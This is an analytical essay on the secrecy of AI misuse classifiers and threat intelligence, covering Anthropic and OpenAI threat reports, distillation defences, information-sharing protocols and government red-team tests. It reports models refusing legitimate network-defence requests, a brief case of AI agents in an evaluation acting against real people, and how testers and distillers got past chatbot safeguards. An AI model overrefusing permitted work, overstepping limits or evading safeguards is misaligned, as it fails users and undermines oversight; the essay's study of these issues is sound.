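Several of Anderson's assumptions fail for a misuse classifier. Only the company's staff can see inside it, so secrecy slows attackers more than it slows the company. This favours secrecy, but the company also loses the help of friendly outsiders, who may be numerous. If a dozen staff with full access are each worth 100 outsiders, together they match 1,200, far fewer than the tens of thousands of outside testers that Anderson noted a large commercial product might have.

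The flaws in a classifier aren't independent. If it relies on a particular phrase, it may miss thousands of harmful messages for the same reason, so someone who finds one miss can find the rest. Fixing a flaw can also create others, as when Anthropic's quick fix for Fable 5 led to more false positives.

Most importantly, Anderson's argument is about flaws, and an attacker's habit isn't a flaw in the classifier. A friendly expert who reads a classifier's published design might notice a mistake in it. If a defender published the six-language routine, that expert would learn nothing about how to improve the rule, and the group would know to change its routine. The case for openness is therefore much stronger for methods than for threat intelligence.

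Anderson also points out an advantage that attackers have in both open and closed systems. If a program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker who needs only one can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of finding that same flaw first. People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, so a classifier probably resembles this program more than one with a few dozen flaws.

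### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate by leaving honest people unable to work out how to satisfy it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses loan applications as an example. Applicants may change details such as how many credit cards they hold to improve their chances, and a lender that expects this can set a stricter rule to compensate. The paper examines what happens if the lender then hides the rule, so that applicants have to guess it from other people's results.

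They define the price of opacity as the rule's error when people must guess it, minus its error when they know it:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here *f* is the lender's rule and *f̂* is what applicants think the rule is. A positive price means secrecy makes the lender's decisions worse.

In an invented example, an AI company relaxes its restrictions for people who defend computer networks, and 100 people apply. The 60 genuine applicants each start with 60 points' worth of evidence, and the 40 impostors each start with 40 points. Anyone can add up to 20 points by sending more documents. Impostors can therefore reach 60 points, so the company sets the pass mark at 70. If everyone knows the mark, the genuine applicants send enough documents to reach it, and the company makes no mistakes. If the mark is secret, 15 genuine applicants guess that 65 is enough and stop there,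 and the company wrongly rejects them. Its error is then 15%, so the price of opacity, meaning the increase in error caused by secrecy, is 15 percentage points.

Secrecy can also reduce errors. Suppose ten of the impostors have better forged documents and could reach 70 if they knew to aim for it. With a public mark, all ten would be accepted and the error would be 10%. With a secret mark, eight of the ten fall short, but so do three genuine applicants. The company then makes five mistakes (two impostors accepted and three genuine applicants rejected), so secrecy lowers the error by 5 percentage points.

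Ghalme and colleagues found a condition that guarantees a positive price. In their model, everyone whose result depends on secrecy would pass if the rule were public and fails when it is secret. Each of these failures either corrects a mistake or creates one. Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the public rule makes, so the price must be positive whenever

share of people whose result changes > 2 × err(*f*, *f*)

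In the first example, 15% of results change and the public rule makes no mistakes, so the condition holds. In the second, 11% change, which is less than twice 10%, so the condition doesn't settle the matter.

The researchers also simulated the effect of secrecy on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an online lending platform. Secrecy raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 when each had seen 4,096. One simulated applicant would have got a loan on her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her details unnecessarily and was refused too. Secrecy did the most harm to people with few contacts on the platform. The researchers' results depend on their assumptions about how people would respond, and they judged each decision against Prosper's own risk scores,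 not whether borrowers repaid.

### Applicants and attackers

Misuse detection differs from lending in who adapts to the rule. Most harmless chatbot users never think about the filter, so hiding it doesn't cause them to guess wrongly. The people who study it and adjust their messages are more often attackers. In this model secrecy only turns passes into failures, which is what a company wants to happen to attackers. The model also makes simplifications that a company screening chatbot traffic would not accept. It treats a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection as equally bad, and it lets people learn from a sample of other people's results but not from repeated attempts of their own.

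The model fits better when harmless people do have to satisfy a rule, as in the invented example or when a biologist rewords a blocked question. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) helps explain the difference. A classifier's owner does better to hide its random choices from a pure adversary, but to reveal them to people whose interests partly match its own. An AI company deals with both, so it has good reason to tell network defenders what evidence would qualify them for access and to keep quiet about how it recognises the parcel group.

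Later research on partly cooperative users has mostly supported some openness. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with being the first to show that the price of opacity can be positive. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In some worst cases, hiding the rule can multiply the limit on the owner's mistakes by

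1 / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how heavily people rely on older rules. If γ is 0.9, the limit becomes ten times as high. This concerns worst cases and doesn't predict how a typical classifier would do. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) also finds that complete opacity isn't always best for the owner, and suggests that regulators limit how vague a rule may be but leave companies some freedom within the limit.

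An experiment in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) supports using randomness as a key. A fixed secret classifier lost its advantage after people pooled 100 or fewer of its decisions. A system that chose at random among several classifiers stayed robust even after full disclosure, because nobody could tell which one they would face. The classifiers were fairly simple and used data such as credit card records. Imitating one that reads language would presumably take many more observations. With random choice, two people could also get different answers to the same harmless question.

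### Testing as if the attacker knows

Researchers who test machine-learning defences now largely follow Kerckhoffs. Carlini and colleagues say the guiding principle is to assume that the attacker has "complete knowledge of the inner workings of the defense". A defence that withstands informed attackers should also withstand uninformed ones, but the reverse isn't true. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with attacks that ignore the defence to be "of very limited utility".

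Many attacks on image classifiers rely on gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. Some defences made the gradients useless, which stopped the standard attacks. Their designers took this as a sign of strength, but the classifiers could still make the same mistakes, and attackers who understood the defence could still find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes this problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences to check whether their original tests had been adequate, and developed attacks suited to each one.

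This principle is about testing a defence, and a company can follow it by giving its own testers full details without publishing them. If the company also tests with people who know nothing about the defence, the gap between the two results shows how much the defence relies on secrecy. For example, if a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages from uninformed testers and 60% from informed ones, its detection rate could fall by 30 percentage points once attackers learn what the informed testers know.

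Patterns from threat intelligence will always do badly in the second test. Informed testers who play the parcel group will stop asking for six languages in the usual order, and that part of the classifier will catch nothing. The pattern still has some use, because the real group may take months to discover that it is being detected this way. But the company shouldn't count the pattern towards any level of protection it promises to maintain.

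### How much time secrecy buys

The best argument for secrecy is that it helps defenders even when it is temporary. In the running example, the parcel group defrauds 40 people a day. Suppose a secret pattern prevents half of these frauds, and the group has a 2% chance each day of working out what the pattern detects. The pattern will last 50 days on average and spare about 1,000 people. If the company published the pattern and the group changed its routine after two days, the pattern would spare 40. Secrecy also makes the group use up time and accounts on failed experiments, each of which gives investigators more evidence.

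Data on software flaws support part of this argument. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, made attacks spread faster and let them reach more of their potential targets. But in a summary for the London School of Economics, the researchers add that the total number of attacks was about the same. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws began sooner but also ended sooner, probably because defenders put countermeasures in place faster.

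Publishing a detection pattern would let attackers start acting on it, as publishing a flaw does, but it might not bring the same benefit. This is because a published flaw prompts many organisations to protect themselves, whereas most would have nothing to fix after learning about an attacker's habit. The study therefore probably understates the value of keeping a detection pattern secret.

The best argument against secrecy is that it lets weaknesses build up unnoticed until they all come out together. For decades, banks have used special processors to protect customers' cash machine PINs. The designs were relatively obscure, and few people outside the payments industry looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and according to Anderson the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had arguably protected the banks for years,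 but it had also kept away people who might have found the problems when they were cheaper to fix.

Secrecy can also benefit a company more than it benefits the public. Swire warned in a 2001 draft that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies have similar incentives. A company that doesn't want to admit its classifier is weak can say that discussing the classifier would help attackers, and outsiders can't easily tell whether this is true.

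Anthropic's September 2026 report calls security through obscurity "no longer viable in this new AI-assisted world" in a passage about criminals who search the internet for exposed computer systems. The passage isn't about detection rules. Owners of unusual systems could once hope that attackers wouldn't bother to understand them, but with AI that now takes little effort. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and other credentials that developers had left inside. An attacker can copy an app and examine it at leisure, but has to test a company's classifier through the company's own service, where each attempt may leave evidence.

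AI could still shorten how long a secret pattern lasts. If automated experiments raised the parcel group's daily chance of success from 2% to 20%, the pattern would last five days on average instead of 50, and spare about 100 people instead of 1,000. Even then, the secret pattern would be worth using because it would spare more people than the published version.

A sudden failure should also do less harm to an AI company than it did to the banks, which had to deal with hardware in the field. The company can retrain a classifier within hours and deploy it within days, provided it knows the old one has stopped working. But a group that has discovered the pattern has good reason to change its routine quietly, and the company may then see fewer flags and conclude that the fraud has stopped. To tell whether it has, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the secret, such as victims'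 complaints or random reviews of conversations.

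## What do companies publish, and what do they share privately?

A finding about an attacker may stay useful longer if it is kept secret, but the attacker's other targets can't act on it if they never hear about it. AI companies therefore share different amounts of detail with different people. Anthropic's practice is the easiest to trace because the company often states who received the details it didn't publish.

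| Who receives it | What Anthropic has given them |
|---|---|
| The public | Accounts of attackers' operations, many of their internet addresses, and overall test results for its safeguards |
| Selected companies | For Apple and Google, how a dating fraud got its apps past store review; for other AI companies, how attackers used their models |
| Governments | Findings on hacking and possible biological misuse |
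| Nobody outside | The details of its threat models, which set out how an attacker might cause harm |

### What a redacted safety report still discloses

In a May 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse met its own standard. Before publishing the report, it removed proprietary information, unfinished analyses and "information that could enable threat actors". A table in the report lists the evidence for each requirement, but two rows contain almost none. Anthropic keeps its threat models "internal only" and does not disclose how it protects models that partners host.

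The public version still includes a good deal about how Anthropic works. The company pays outside firms to look for stolen access keys and jailbreaks for sale. It can often fix a weakness in a classifier within one to ten days, but a more fundamental problem may take weeks or months. It expected highly effective, all-purpose jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than about 10–20% of days. An attacker who had found a weakness could use these figures to judge how quickly to exploit it, but they wouldn't help anyone find one.

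The test results are harder to interpret. The safeguards blocked 64.6% of the questions in one public test of hazardous biology knowledge and 72.3% in another. Anthropic never meant to block everything in these tests, because the people who wrote them had left out the most dangerous questions to avoid spreading them, so the rates are not as poor as they look. In an internal trial about planning an attack, the safeguards blocked 100%. That trial is the closest of the three to the danger Anthropic is worried about, but outsiders can't examine it.

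Anthropic also reports blocking 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised harmful requests. The requests were all versions of 25 questions, so the result is better evidence of how well the classifiers handle disguises than of the range of subjects they cover.

### Case studies without detection rules

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report gives more detail about attackers than about how the company detects them. It lists indicators such as domain names, internet addresses and social media accounts. The company says it hopes to help other developers recognise similar patterns, inform governments and civil society, and strengthen collective defences. It usually describes how it will catch the same people again only in general terms, for example by saying that it has "built detections around its behavioral signature".

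One case shows what Anthropic publishes and what it shares privately. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic published web addresses and app names that many organisations could block. It sent Apple and Google the identities of the apps' publishers and the details of how the apps had escaped review, since those two companies run the stores and were the ones who could act on this information. A full public description might have taught other fraudsters how to escape review.

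In another case, a French advertising company ran about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic printed a sample and made the full list "available separately".

The case studies do reveal something about how Anthropic detects misuse. Anthropic explains that it noticed signs of coordination when the fake news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Members of an Iranian propaganda operation hid their location but named their own institutions while talking to Claude. Other propagandists can read about both mistakes and avoid them. Anthropic seems willing to explain how it solved a finished case but not what would trigger its systems in the future. But if another group is still making the same mistake, explaining the finished case also reveals what could expose that group.

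Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries in the biology cases. It says it also withheld the specific biological agents, although it names the virus in the first case. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they intended harm, so naming them could have unfairly exposed them to harm.

Anthropic was surprisingly open about the limits of the biology classifier, which let most of the work through in two cases involving venoms and toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to judge experts' research on new compounds. A hostile expert could learn from the disclosure where the classifier is weak, but governments and other companies need to know that a classifier can't settle such cases. It also supports Anthropic's preferred policy of offering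 the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

Publication probably didn't tip off most of these groups, because Anthropic had already banned their accounts. One operator, who ran a platform for researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, regained access within days of a ban in May 2026, months before the report came out.

### How OpenAI and Google compare

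OpenAI's threat reports follow a similar pattern. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Its headings deal with who ran each operation, what they produced and what impact it had, but not how OpenAI found the accounts.

The Russian operation included a fake research centre that recruited people in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI believed these employees did not know whom they were working for. When a company names such a centre, it warns the public but may also embarrass deceived employees who did honest research.

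OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that some use different AI models for different parts of an operation. Each company may then see only a harmless-looking piece, which favours more sharing between companies.

Google has taken a middle course between publishing indicators and sharing them privately. It put some indicators for the February 2026 edition of its AI threat tracker in a free collection for registered users. A small organisation can get them without an invitation, but so can an attacker who registers. Google also described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning. It said its systems had recognised the campaign in real time, but gave no detection rule.

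### Why Anthropic says more about distillation

That campaign was an attempt at distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. The most valuable material is often the reasoning the original model produces before it answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* called for rapid, coordinated action by AI companies and policymakers.

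In October the company described its own defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. A Chinese news report by 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three layers of defence:

- Newer accounts can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to get at protected reasoning.
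- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts at extraction, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic charges for the requests it blocks.

In 许's account, Anthropic named some types of distillation attempt that the classifier had stopped, but did not explain how the classifier recognises them. The distillers who made those attempts already knew about them. In most of the September cases, Anthropic disclosed less about its defences and withheld the same kind of detail.

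The extra openness makes sense for two of the layers. A rule against editing old messages works whether or not attackers know about it, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. A charge for blocked requests works better if attackers know about it, because it can't deter those who haven't heard of it.

Anthropic also wanted other companies to follow. According to 许, it warned that distillers would otherwise move to less protected models. It had seen this happen. In September, Anthropic reported that staff at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities and turned to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but it also says it turned away meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' paid traffic.

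OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, explains that the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning and did not break encryption or reach stored conversations. In November, OpenAI reported results from its own tests. The average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning was 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

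OpenAI's figures are easier to interpret than Anthropic's because OpenAI ran the same attacks against two models, while Anthropic could count only the real harvesting it noticed. OpenAI's figures also show how vulnerable the older model was to these attacks, which would help distillers for as long as they could use that model.

### Do detailed threat reports help attackers?

Security companies were arguing about publication long before AI companies began writing threat reports. AI made the argument more urgent because a model might turn a written description of malware into a program.

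In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* (2025), Flores, Huq and colleagues tested whether an AI model could recreate a spying group's tools from a report that their own company, Trend Micro, had published. The model's code resembled the original tools as far as the report described them, and more detailed reports led to more accurate code. Someone with technical skill would still have had to finish the code.

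The experiment demonstrated the method on one group's tools, and Flores and colleagues don't report how often it would work. The experiment also used a 2025 model. Newer models probably leave less work for a person to finish, so the results may understate the present risk.

The researchers also worried that criminals would copy the methods in a published report, which could lead investigators to blame the wrong group. This is less of a problem for a misuse classifier, which should stop the copy as well as the original.

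Flores and colleagues concluded that publication of threat intelligence reports should continue and that its benefits far outweigh the risks. They asked publishers to consider how AI could misuse a description and to test this themselves. They had no doubt that criminals read such reports, since members of the Conti ransomware gang discussed several of them in leaked messages.

Sharing the details privately instead of publishing them would leave out many of the defenders who most need help. The victims in Anthropic's September report include a non-profit organisation, companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and the owners of ordinary websites. Few organisations like these have an analyst who belongs to a private sharing group. Some would benefit if their security supplier belonged to one, but that would protect only the supplier's paying customers.

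How long an indicator lasts matters a great deal here. Suppose the parcel-fraud group uses a web address that phone companies can block. Private sharing would reach companies that serve 60% of the people the group targets, while publication would reach companies that serve 95%. If the group would take 20 days to notice a private block but only two days to notice a published one, the two options give

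private: 0.60 × 20 = 12 days of full protection

public: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 days

Private sharing is much better in this case. But if the group changes its address every two days anyway, private sharing gives only 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 days, while publication still gives 1.9. Companies therefore have good reason to publish addresses that attackers will soon abandon, and to be more careful with habits that might last for months. An address from an operation the company has already shut down is also a good candidate for publication, because the attackers know that someone has found them.

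### The Traffic Light Protocol

Defenders can share information with each other without publishing it, using the Traffic Light Protocol's labels to show how widely recipients may share it. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, maintains the standard.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the original exchange |
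| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

Suppose a phone company gives the AI company a list of the parcel group's web addresses, marked Amber+Strict. The AI company's investigators may show the list to colleagues who need it but may not forward it to a bank. The label does not settle whether engineers may train a classifier on the list and then let millions of people send messages to that classifier. The protocol governs who may see information, and its current version leaves its use in automated exchanges to the designers of those exchanges.

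A less well-known scheme, the Permissible Actions Protocol, sets out what recipients may do with shared information. Its red label allows only actions that outsiders can't detect, such as searching one's own records. Its green label allows active measures, including blocking. These labels suit misuse classifiers well, because a company could use red information for offline monitoring and keep it out of any filter that users can test. It would still need the supplier's permission to ban an account based on what it found, since the user would notice the ban.

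Neither scheme is legally binding in itself, so a supplier that needs enforceable restrictions has to put them in a contract. The contract also has to cover what happens to a classifier already trained on the information.

### Sharing between AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that held the workshops on nuclear security, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share more sensitive information. The agreement covers weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats such as attempts at misuse, and worrying new capabilities. The members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

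Outsiders can see that the agreement exists but not how much the members share under it. The best public evidence comes from individual cases, although the companies don't say whether they shared the information through the forum. After OpenAI sent a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, Anthropic found an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya. In the dating fraud, Anthropic passed information to the companies whose models had written suggested replies and made profile pictures.

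Companies can share information that improves detection without revealing their classifiers' rules. OpenAI could tell Anthropic which accounts looked suspicious and why, and Anthropic could then search its own records. Each company would keep its own classifier. If they all used the same one, an attacker who found a way past it at one company could use the same method at all the others.

A forum of large companies leaves out smaller developers, and attackers can turn to those developers instead. It also concentrates information, so a criminal who bribed a single employee at any member company could expose every member's contributions. Members therefore have reason to share conclusions more freely than raw records.

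Companies also share information with governments, usually about cases with victims or a possible threat to national security. Governments can supply information too, as the NNSA did with its list of nuclear risk indicators. Unlike a company, a government can arrest people or warn a victim abroad, so its officials may want the company to delay a ban while they investigate.

### What the law allows companies to redact

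No general rule requires companies to publish threat intelligence. The main transparency rules for advanced AI cover companies' plans and reports on severe risks, and they allow redactions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify any redactions, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

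The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The European Commission's AI Office receives much fuller versions.

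To prevent abuse of secrecy, California relies mainly on a public explanation and on records that companies must keep, while the European code gives more of the withheld material to a regulator. Under either system, readers may still find it hard to tell whether a redaction is necessary or just convenient for the company. But California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company may withhold how a classifier works but can't falsely claim that it succeeded.

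Both sets of rules are aimed at extreme harms. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from the parcel group would fall far below these thresholds. The company can decide whether to publish anything about the group, subject to ordinary privacy and defamation laws.

Anthropic's May 2025 report predates SB 53, but it is an example of a short explanation of redactions. It lists three broad categories of missing material and marks only a few of the places where passages are missing. A more useful notice would give a reason for each omission, so readers could tell whether a missing result concerned attackers or trade secrets.

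### Safety classifiers that anyone can download

Some companies have instead released whole classifiers. Meta published the first version of Llama Guard in December 2023, including the trained parameters. It wanted researchers to develop the classifier further and adapt it to their own needs. A small developer that can't afford to build a safety classifier can download one and change the categories of harm that it looks for.

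The release revealed little or no threat intelligence. Meta had trained the classifier on about 14,000 examples, based largely on already public prompts written by another company's testers. Meta's staff labeled the examples, which described broad kinds of harm rather than the habits of particular criminals.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, separates the classifier from the rules it enforces. A developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reads it along with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks it. OpenAI chose this design so that developers could apply their own rules, change them without retraining, and read the model's explanation of a decision. It recommended the approach for new harms and for developers with few labelled examples, but acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can perform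 better.

This design comes closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than most. Anyone can inspect the model, while each developer can keep its policy private and replace it in minutes. If the AI company wrote the six-language routine into its policy, someone who downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard would learn nothing about the routine.

Attackers can also download these models and practise on them with no limits and no record of their attempts. What they learn may work against a company that uses the same model. Public classifiers could serve as the reference models that Hughes and colleagues described for membership inference.

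Even if the company keeps the policy private, the parcel group can still test it through the company's product, and anyone who stole the policy could read it.

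## Who can check a secret detector, and what can a wrongly blocked user do?

A company that hides its classifier from criminals also hides it from customers, researchers and legislators, who then have to take its accuracy partly on trust. Outsiders can check some of that accuracy without the company's help, and more if the company shares information.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Its staff tried to get help planning a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce information that could help someone carry out an attack. The tests triggered safeguards on every platform,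 including refusals and account suspensions, but the testers got past them. GAO adds that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into workable plans within hours, when this could otherwise have taken weeks or months.

GAO's staff checked the plans with outside experts. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the experts included a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies.

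GAO's tests are strong evidence that the safeguards could fail, but they don't show how often. GAO ran one test on each platform, assigned the scenarios at random, and labelled the platforms A to D, so readers can't rank them. All four companies told GAO their products had improved since the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

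Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO still considered the information sufficient for an attack. A company that grades answers one at a time can find few violations and miss the danger of the answers combined.

Covert testers also can't see offline monitoring. After the tests, one company suspended GAO's account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Another company might have flagged the account on the first day without taking any visible action.

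A larger test can better show how often safeguards fail. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes how CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots. Eight of the ten helped with planning violence, two of them in nearly every exchange.

Outsiders could check false-positive rates too. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, someone who sent 6,000 ordinary questions would expect about three refusals, so 15 would be a good reason to doubt the figure. But the questions would have to resemble normal traffic, and only the company knows exactly what that looks like.

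All these tests would probably miss a rule based on threat intelligence. GAO's testers had no reason to ask for delivery notices in six languages, so they could not have found out whether such a rule catches the parcel-fraud group or wrongly blocks a real courier.

### What bug bounties add

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Participants know more than GAO's testers did, since the company tells them what counts as a success. It also permits them to try. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge got feedback as well. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), bounties attract many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams can find subtler weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to discover.

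Anthropic's bounty doesn't pay people for showing that a classifier blocks harmless users, so it checks only for the other kind of error, failing to block misuse. A bounty for wrong blocks would be harder to run because participants and the company would argue about which borderline requests were harmless.

OpenAI describes another kind of partial access, in which outside assessors review the methods and evidence behind a company's tests without running the tests. It hopes to use such reviews where direct access is impractical. They would suit a secret classifier quite well, because an assessor could have asked Anthropic how many harmless prompts it used to test its nuclear classifier, and whether the final figures came from new prompts, without learning what was on the government's list.

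### What government testers received

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have had much more access. Anthropic gave them prototypes of its Constitutional Classifiers before release, and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also shared descriptions of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses, detailed content rules and the classifiers' scores.

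OpenAI gave AISI similar help with testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans and some other protections for the tests, so AISI could examine parts of the system separately. Without this access, an outsider whose attack fails doesn't know which layer stopped it, and a strong layer may hide a weak one.

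One discovery made through this access led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of weaknesses instead of the single case. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, policy enforcement and classifier training. The teams met about once a week from May to August 2025, and OpenAI created new test versions in response to AISI's findings.

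AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of testing. Finding a general way around the whole system then took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and eventually banned the account. OpenAI points out that real attackers would lack the testers' information and privileges. The tests were therefore harsher than most real attacks, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, but weaknesses found this way may be very hard to exploit in practice.

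Giving testers deeper access puts secrecy at greater risk. The testers received scores and design documents that the companies keep from users, and a thief who obtained them would learn far more than most people could through adversarial probing.

The public has learned about this work mainly from the two companies, which published their accounts on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute confirmed that it had received non-public tools and details of safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts. Neither post gives detection rates from before and after the changes, or mentions tests of how often the classifiers block harmless users or reveal their training examples.

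### Access that depends on goodwill

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had checked them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

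The US reversed its position in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that testing would continue, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (both quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

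Even basic information about who tests which models can become unavailable to the public. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit models to CAISI before release, then removed the details from its website within about a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

### Refusals to network defenders

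None of these tests looked closely at people who need to discuss attacks in order to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each conversation consisted of one legitimate request and one answer.

The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases and counted vague answers that avoided useful detail as well as outright denials.

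Some of the most urgent work fared worst. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. They refused none about reading logs. Requests with offensive terms such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to meet a refusal as requests without them, and telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make things worse:

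| What the request contained | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive terms | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A statement of authorisation, among requests with offensive terms | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The 50% in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks because it represents only about five refusals. The percentages imply that about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained offensive terms, and that about ten of those also stated authorisation.

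By the same arithmetic, roughly 255 of the 291 refusals involved no offensive term, so a list of forbidden words can't explain most of them. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical representation of the whole request (an AUC of 0.827), but barely better than chance from the offensive terms and statements of authorisation alone (0.572). They think the models react to how close a request is in meaning to a harmful one. This may partly explain the 2.72-fold difference, because people who use the word "payload" are probably asking about different tasks from people who don't.

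Campbell and colleagues suggest that statements of authorisation have this effect because models have learned to distrust them, since attackers make them too. When the team removed the statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they appear to have retried only requests that had already been refused, in which case the rate could only fall, and some requests might have succeeded on a second attempt even with the statements left in.

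All three models date from 2024, and the study measured refusals in their answers, not blocks by separate misuse classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models, so it is unclear whether refusal rates have changed. In April 2026 security researchers were still complaining about blocks, saying that Claude Code had begun to stop work it had allowed days earlier (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Anthropic has since said that anyone can use its general models to review code or fix known flaws, but that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, one of the tasks the 2024 models refused most.

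### How much should a block message explain?

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reproduces the message he received when Claude Code blocked his request. The message named a broad category, "violative cyber content", and linked to a form where he could apply for an adjustment. It didn't identify the passage that caused the block.

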